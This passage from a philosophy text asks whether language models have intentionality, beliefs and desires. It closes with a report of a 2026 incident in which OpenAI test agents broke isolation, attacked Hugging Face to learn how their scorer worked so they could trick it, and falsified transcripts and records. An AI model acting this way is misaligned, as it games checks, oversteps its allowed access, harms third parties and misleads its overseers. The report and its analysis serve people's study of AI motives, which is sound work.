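Searle also claims that a mind has *intrinsic intentionality*, meaning that its states are about things regardless of what anyone else thinks, while a program has only the intentionality its programmers and users give it. When an adding machine prints "4", the mark means four to the person reading it and nothing to the machine. Schweizer similarly says that describing a thermostat's metal strip as representing the temperature is a useful convention, but the strip isn't literally about anything.

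Searle later reduced the argument to two premises, that programs are purely formal and that minds have intrinsic content. It follows that a program alone can't be a mind. The argument assumes that we know what intrinsic content is, and it's unclear whether he thinks the right inner organisation would produce it. According to *Can Computers Think?*, the brain's elements cause mental processes, which are also realised in the structure those elements make up. This sounds as if a suitable structure might be enough to produce intrinsic content.

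Searle's reply to another objection suggests otherwise. He imagines a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, in which every connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The same pattern of signals passes through the pipes as through the brain, and the right answers come out. Searle denies that anything here understands Chinese, because he thinks the pipes copy the formal structure of the brain's activity but not its power to produce intentional states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies his wider target as functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever material plays that role.

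Searle compares the brain's power to produce intentional states to a leaf's power to make sugar, which a computer simulation of photosynthesis lacks. He allows that Martians with a different chemistry might have intentional states and calls this an empirical question. We can test whether something makes sugar because we can detect sugar without knowing what made it. But the pipes already match the brain in their answers and in the relations among their inner states, and Searle doesn't say what other product we should try to detect.

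### Experience as the missing ingredient

The missing product might be conscious experience. On one view, known as *phenomenal intentionality*, what it is like to have a thought determines what the thought is about. Its defenders include Terence Horgan, who set it out with John Tienson in 2002. Combined with a claim about what is possible, the view leads to a strong conclusion:

1. A thought's content depends ultimately on what it is like to have the thought.
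2. Two systems could have all the same relations, inside and out, while only one of them had experiences.
3. Therefore two systems could have all the same relations while only one of them had thoughts about anything.

Defenders still accept that relations partly determine what a thought is about. For instance, experience might make a thought be about a clear liquid that quenches thirst, while the thinker's dealings with actual water make it about water. A sleeping woman also still believes that Paris is in France, although she isn't experiencing anything to do with Paris. Her belief might get its content from the conscious thoughts it would produce if she woke up, but its connection to those thoughts is also a relation. The second premise is also doubtful, since being able to imagine a system without experiences doesn't show that one is possible.

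BonJour builds on an argument by Thomas Nagel and Frank Jackson. Jackson's scientist, Mary, knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room, and she seems to learn something when she first sees red. BonJour holds that the argument applies equally to the content of thoughts, so that somebody could know every physical fact about a man without knowing what the man was thinking about. Critics of Jackson often reply that Mary learns a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew, and one could reply to BonJour in the same way.

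If content depends on something beyond relations, a law of nature might still link it to certain kinds of behaviour, and that behaviour would then be a sign of content. But to establish such a law, we would have to compare relations with contents in many different systems, and each of us can check contents directly only in ourselves.

### Whether people have intrinsic content

Dennett replies that people don't have intrinsic content either. In a 1987 example, he imagines moving a drinks machine that accepts American quarters to Panama, where quarter-balboas work just as well. Accepting a quarter-balboa would have been a mistake in America, but in Panama it is what the machine's new owners want. The machine's insides are the same in both countries, so they can't determine which coin its accepting state is about.

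Dennett thinks the content of human mental states is derived too. As Allen summarises his argument, we can't say what our mental states are about without knowing what they are for, and what they are for depends on our bodies' role as survival machines for our genes.

Searle could object that "derived" now has a different sense, because the drinks machine derives its content from people who have thoughts, and natural selection has none. That is true, but it makes Dennett's position more attractive. If every system had to derive its content from an earlier thinker, content could never have arisen. Selection can produce it without anything having intrinsic content. Those who believe that Swampman has thoughts from his first moment will reject this appeal to history, but they face a similar question. If a woman thinks about a quarter, something must make her thought about that coin and not about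 a Panamanian coin she couldn't tell from it. The natural answer appeals to her relations to coins, such as which ones she has handled or would accept.

In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) challenged anyone who claimed that the robot Cog would lack intrinsic intentionality to name something it would therefore fail to do. He was working on Cog with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It had humanlike eyes and arms and was meant to learn through a long infancy. If Cog could find a thorn in its finger, register it as something bad and pull it out, its builders would see no point in the objection.

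This doesn't prove there is no intrinsic content. Searle had said in 1980 that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He can also infer that other people have intrinsic content, because their brains are like his. But the inference doesn't identify which feature of a brain is responsible, so he can't use it to decide whether a Martian or a machine has intrinsic content.

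## Reading the behaviour of language models

Dennett expected Cog to learn by seeing and handling things, but the machines that people now talk to most, chatbots such as ChatGPT, learned mainly from text. They run on *language models*. A language model is a network of numerical settings, or *weights*, that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. After "The cat sat on the", for example, it should give "mat" a higher probability than "aardvark". To generate text, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network to predict a huge amount of human writing, then adjust it to favour replies that people or other models rate highly.

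To interpret one, we have to decide what counts as an output and what counts as the system.

### Tokens, assertions and actions

If the outputs are tokens, we can study a language model's behaviour in ways that nobody has ever been able to study an animal's. The network gives a probability to every next token after any text it can take in, so we can calculate its policy for any conversation. We can also return a conversation to an earlier point and rerun it as often as we want.

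"It's raining" and "Il pleut" mean the same thing but have almost no tokens in common, so to say that a model has repeated or contradicted itself, we have to treat its outputs as assertions and group them by meaning.

Suppose a model outputs "It's raining" and then "It's dry outside". If a woman contradicted herself like this, we could check whether she took an umbrella. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a pure conversation has no firm line between acting and communicating, so it isn't obvious which of the two sentences gives the model's belief. We can start by assuming that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, but with a language model both the beliefs and the desires are unknown, as they were with Ada and the melon.

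The paper suggests studying models that can act, such as those that write and run code. If a model tells its user that a file is worthless but makes a backup before changing it, the backup is evidence that the model doesn't believe what it said. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses *language agents*, which use a language model to record their observations and make plans in ordinary sentences. It argues that such agents can have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories. They fit Fodor's picture of beliefs as inner sentences surprisingly well, since we can open an agent's memory and read the sentences stored there. But a stored sentence such as "The shop shuts at six" is a poor candidate for a belief unless it guides what the agent does. We can test this by changing "six" to "five" and seeing whether the agent sets out earlier.

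### The network, the conversation or the character

One user may ask a model to defend vegetarianism while another asks it to defend eating meat. If the system we are interpreting is the model itself, it is hard to say what it believes about meat. Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. The hardware is a bad candidate because one computer can handle many conversations at once, and a company can move a conversation between computers without the user noticing.

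Chalmers calls this entity a *quasi-agent*. It has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whether or not it really believes anything. He accepts that language models are too inconsistent to interpret this way on some subjects, but thinks they are consistent enough on others to have many quasi-beliefs. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) complains that Chalmers concentrates on mechanics and leaves out experience. People who think content depends on experience will agree, but they still have to decide where the system ends. Experiments can help them do that.

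Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran such an experiment with two networks. One of their tasks used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them. They had a network write several separate pieces of reasoning about how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf, and after each piece they asked it several times for a probability. In a typical case, about half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If the reasoning had made no difference, answers that followed the same piece should have been no more alike than answers that followed different ones.

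The network also mattered. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict answers that followed a different piece about the same case, though answers that followed the same piece were better predictors.

A third candidate is the character that the chatbot presents. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions, in which a fair player picks an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may claim to have picked an object, answer every question sensibly and finally name an object that fits. But if we rerun the step in which it names the object, it may name a different one that fits the answers equally well, which suggests that it had never picked one. We couldn't have discovered this from a single game. A model that wrote down its choice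 in private notes before the first question would name the same object however often we reran that step.

Where we should draw the system's boundary may therefore depend on what we want to predict. A model's answers about chemistry change little between conversations, so we can attribute them to the network. Its suspicions about a Werewolf player may belong to one conversation. If a user asks it to play a pirate and it says that it wants gold, its answer is evidence about the pirate character.

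### Meaning from a library

Searle said that an adding machine's "4" means four only to the person who reads it. A language model's sentences might likewise get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) develops this idea into a position called *bibliotechnism*, which holds that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopy's meaning is *derivative*. A copy of the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" refers to the poet because the original does, even if the page fell into the copier by accident.

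Language models often write sentences that aren't copies of anything, so a bibliotechnist has to explain how a new sentence can have derivative meaning. Lederman and Mahowald begin with a machine that picks single words at random from its training text. Each word is a copy and keeps its meaning, but if the words happen to form a sentence, this is a fluke, as if the wind had blown sand into the shape of writing. Another machine replaces the names in a sentence. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has written it before, but it has a meaning because the machine reliably preserves the structure of the original.

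Grammatical structure isn't enough, since a grammatical sentence can be nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models pass on *intelligibility*, where a string of words is intelligible if somebody could understand it by the conventions of the language. A rough test supports this, since models trained on intelligible text write intelligible text and models trained on gibberish write gibberish. A new sentence can therefore inherit the meanings of its words from the training text, along with whatever binds them together.

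Newly coined names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if it was really new, no earlier text had used it for him, so it can't have inherited its reference from earlier texts. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might supply the reference, and raise a problem for each.

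| Whose intentions? | Problem |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's replies during training | Models without this training also seem to write meaningful text. |
| The model's makers | They might have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. |
| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process could produce the same prompt without any user. |
| The reader | If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before rain, readers could learn from it, but the frog would not be speaking English. |

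Lederman and Mahowald think the last option is the most promising for a bibliotechnist. But if the model has intentions, none of the four options is needed, because it could intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, just as people intend the names they coin to refer to somebody. Lederman and Mahowald therefore treat new names as some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

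The evidence is modest, because a model might pass on the human practice of coining names in the same way as it passes on intelligibility. Human writers often introduce a new name by describing its bearer, so the training text contains this practice as well as the names themselves. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for the simpler reply that the new names don't refer to anybody.

We could test for the supposed intention as in twenty questions, by stopping the text after the statement that Starlight was born in the eighteenth century and asking many times who Starlight is. If the answer is always Robespierre, the model had probably settled on him, but it had not if the answer is sometimes Danton.

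Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, denies that chatbots' outputs literally mean anything. On this view, we make believe that they do, and we can still learn from them much as we learn from scientific instruments. This explains how a chatbot can be useful without having thoughts. It is less clear why the make-believe should help us predict the chatbot's next output, since that output doesn't depend on what we imagine. Dennett could answer that it helps because we are seeing a real pattern in the chatbot's behaviour.

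### Beliefs and desires of its own

*Interpretationism* covers views like Dennett's, which tie a system's beliefs and desires to how well they predict its actions. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply it to ChatGPT in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). To find out what ChatGPT wants, an interpretationist has to compare hypotheses, such as that it wants to help its users or that it wants to write whatever they will rate highly. Both fit most conversations, but they predict different replies to a user who would be happier with a false answer than a true one.

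Lederman and Mahowald judge such hypotheses by their accuracy, the range of circumstances they cover and how easily we can derive predictions from them. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may go on to say that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. As with Dennett's chess computer, we can predict this much more easily from the model's supposed beliefs about Lu and about professors in general than from its inner workings.

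Attributing beliefs to a language model can help us predict its answers even when it invents something. If it answers without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will also place Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, attributing beliefs about Lu would no longer help. If its answers about everything were this inconsistent, an interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs.

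Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also look inside the network. They ask whether language models have internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They take five conditions on representation from existing theories. Roughly, an internal state should carry information about the world, influence what the system does, take part in sensible reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and come from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five, and that training counts as the selection process.

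The main example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The lists didn't include the rules or mention a board, but the network learned to output mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained a second program, called a *probe*, to predict from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

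A successful probe shows that information about the board is present, but the network might not use it. The researchers therefore also changed the network's internal activity, and its moves changed as if the board were different. This is evidence about the kind of relations between inner states and outputs that Block's table of conversations lacks. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to go further and interpret a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and subjective probabilities.

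Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about dispositions to act. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find language models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a more confident view in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They observe that language models answer questions and make suggestions. Someone who answers a question normally knows something, and someone who knows something believes it, so they conclude that language models have beliefs. They argue for desires and intentions in a similar way. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this is very different from their own method of checking models against existing theories.

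A sceptic can object that "answer" is already an intentional word. When a cash register adds 7 and 5 and prints "12", we might say that it has answered a question, but we don't conclude that it believes anything. Cappelen and Dever are right that we don't need a complete theory of mind before we describe what a chatbot does. But we can't assume that its output is an answer in the sense that implies knowledge, because that is part of what we want to find out.

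### Why human-like text is weak evidence

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) warned that the better these models imitate human language, the more likely we are to see them as human. Shanahan thought that words such as "knows" and "believes" strengthen this tendency. But even an observer without it would have a problem with the evidence.

Suppose a chatbot outputs "Please don't switch me off." We might expect this sentence in 50% of conversations about switching it off if it feared that, and in 40% if it didn't, because people have written many stories in which robots plead for their lives. The plea would then be weak evidence of fear, since it is only 1.25 times as likely (0.5 / 0.4) with the fear as without it. If a machine that had never received any human text began to send an equivalent message, we couldn't explain it as imitation, and the ratio could be enormous.

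A language model's sensible remarks on most subjects raise the same difficulty. People wrote the training text because of what they believed and wanted, so a good imitation of it will look as if beliefs and desires produced it, whether or not they did.

A language model trained only to predict text may still have beliefs. Researchers trained Othello-GPT only to predict moves, and it learned to keep track of the board, probably because this improved its predictions. Keeping track of the world may similarly help a language model predict what people write about it. The useful evidence comes from situations in which mere imitation and belief lead to different outputs. Experimenters have looked for such situations by rewording questions, reordering the options and changing the stakes.

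### Rewording the question and changing the stakes

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues applied decision theory to language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, and looked for a single set of values that would explain all of a model's choices. They found that larger models' choices fitted such a set better and were less likely to form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4o's choices also implied that it valued lives in some countries more than lives in others.

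The researchers presented each pair of outcomes in both orders. If a model always picks the first option, it chooses each outcome half the time. This looks like indifference, but the model may have ignored the outcomes altogether.

Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell objected in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that small changes to such tests can alter the results. When they repeated the comparison of lives and let GPT-4o give a neutral answer, it mostly did. This is compatible with the consistency that Mazeika's team found, since a slight leaning can decide a forced choice the same way every time. A person who thinks all lives are equally valuable might have such leanings too. Still, the neutral answers are a good reason not to treat forced choices as evidence of how strongly a model prefers one life to another, or of what it would do if nobody made it choose.

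Earlier researchers found that language models make contradictory choices when the same question is framed differently, and that their stated beliefs don't match their actions. Smolin and Wilder note that people are inconsistent in these ways too, and ask instead how well a single belief predicts all of a model's answers.

They gave each model 500 cases in each of three domains. It had to judge whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease, whether a player was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, they asked 16 separate questions. Three asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of the decisions came in sets of three that should have the same answer, as in this simplified example:

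| Framing | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Act if the probability is above 20%. |
| Costs | Wrongly failing to act is four times as bad as wrongly acting. |
| Bet | Acting wins 4 points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. |

If *p* is the probability of the event, the bet is worth taking when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 20%. The costs lead to the same threshold.

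Smolin and Wilder assumed that the model had one degree of belief about each case, and that a higher degree always made it more likely to act. Leaving out a constant, one version of their rule is:

> odds that the model acts = (odds of the event, according to its belief / odds at the threshold)^β

Here β measures how strictly the model follows the threshold. Suppose β is 3 and the threshold is 1/3, which gives odds of 0.5. If the model's degree of belief in the event is 0.6, its odds are 1.5, three times the threshold odds, so the odds that it acts are 3³ = 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If its degree of belief is 0.2, the odds that it acts are 1 to 8, a probability of 11%.

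The researchers inferred the belief from a model's answers to some of the questions and used it to predict the answers to others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the single belief with two numbers didn't noticeably improve the predictions. They also remained accurate for a framing or a domain that the researchers had left out when estimating the rule. Weaker models did worse on all of these tests.

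For the best models, asking once for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive success of using all the other answers. Framing still affected weaker models, which often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was presented as a bet. These effects largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds are shown.

A simple calculator that compares a patient's risk with a threshold would also pass the test for kidney disease, but it could not pass the tests for Werewolf and social science, as the same language model does. This makes it less plausible that a separate rule for each task explains the model's behaviour. The results are weaker evidence about desires, because most of the decisions came with instructions about what to aim for. The decisions were also only words about imagined situations, and Smolin and Wilder want to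 try tasks with more than one step. They add that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues tested how far models pursue a goal they are given. The tasks required a model to gather information, think carefully and carry out a plan. A model may fail at such a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. To separate these explanations, the researchers tested each model on parts of the task and used the results to estimate how well it could do on the whole. Suppose a model would succeed 80% of the time if it used all its abilities and 20% if it made no effort. If it succeeds 50% of the time, it is roughly halfway between making no effort and using all its abilities.

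Most of the models tested from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not make full use of their abilities. Each model's score was fairly similar across tasks, and prompts that urged it to try harder made only a moderate difference. The models were available in early 2025, so the scores may not apply to current ones. But the method answers a common objection to tests of goals, that a system may have the goal and fail because it lacks the ability.

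### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent a computer security task, and an automatic scorer would check whether the agent had succeeded. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, about 1,200 communicated with one another, and about 700 joined the attack.

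Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research non-profit, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. An obvious alternative, that the agents wanted to steal the answers, could also explain the attack itself, so the best evidence of their motive is what they did and wrote beforehand.

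Days before the attack, the agents had found a way to produce the answers themselves. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of each agent's work and fail any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the answers to their own tasks, because they thought just seeing them would get an agent disqualified. An agent that only wanted the answers would have had no reason to avoid them.

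As far as the investigators know, the belief was false because OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. Stout prefers to explain actions directly by facts, but here the facts alone make the agents' continued search look pointless, and we need the false belief to explain it.

The agents also wrote out their reasoning as they worked. In a summary of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. Others hoped to find solutions to particular tasks or to gain resources that the agents could share. Such reasoning is human-like text and would be weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger here because it fits what the agents did over several days.

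A second question was whether the agents meant to deceive people. They tried to alter the records of their work, and an altered record could mislead a human reader as well as the scorer. Tom's call raised the same difficulty, because he could have meant it to change Sam's beliefs or only his movements. The investigators searched the agents' reasoning for plans to deceive humans and found that the agents rarely seemed to have this motive. The agents expected another model to read the records and aimed most of their efforts at that model.

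It is also unclear whether to look for motives in each agent or in the group. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning, "We should obey collective", and reports that the agent tried to delay before it apparently gave in. The group seems to have had a goal that its members did not always share. But some of the agents that took these risks thought they had already disqualified themselves, so they may have felt they had little to lose. To show that an agent put the group first, we would need cases where it expected to pass and took the risk anyway.

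The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts, far more than they could read in the time they had. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it all. Mother Jones reports that they noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases the investigators saw were small.

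We could separate the two main motives more directly by giving two groups of agents the answers to their tasks, and truthfully telling only the second group that nobody would check how they got them. If the agents wanted the answers, both groups should lose interest in Hugging Face, but if they wanted to understand the scorer so that they could pass, only the second group should. The agents that already had their answers and still joined the attack were in much the same position as the first group, but nobody had told any agents that their methods would go unchecked.
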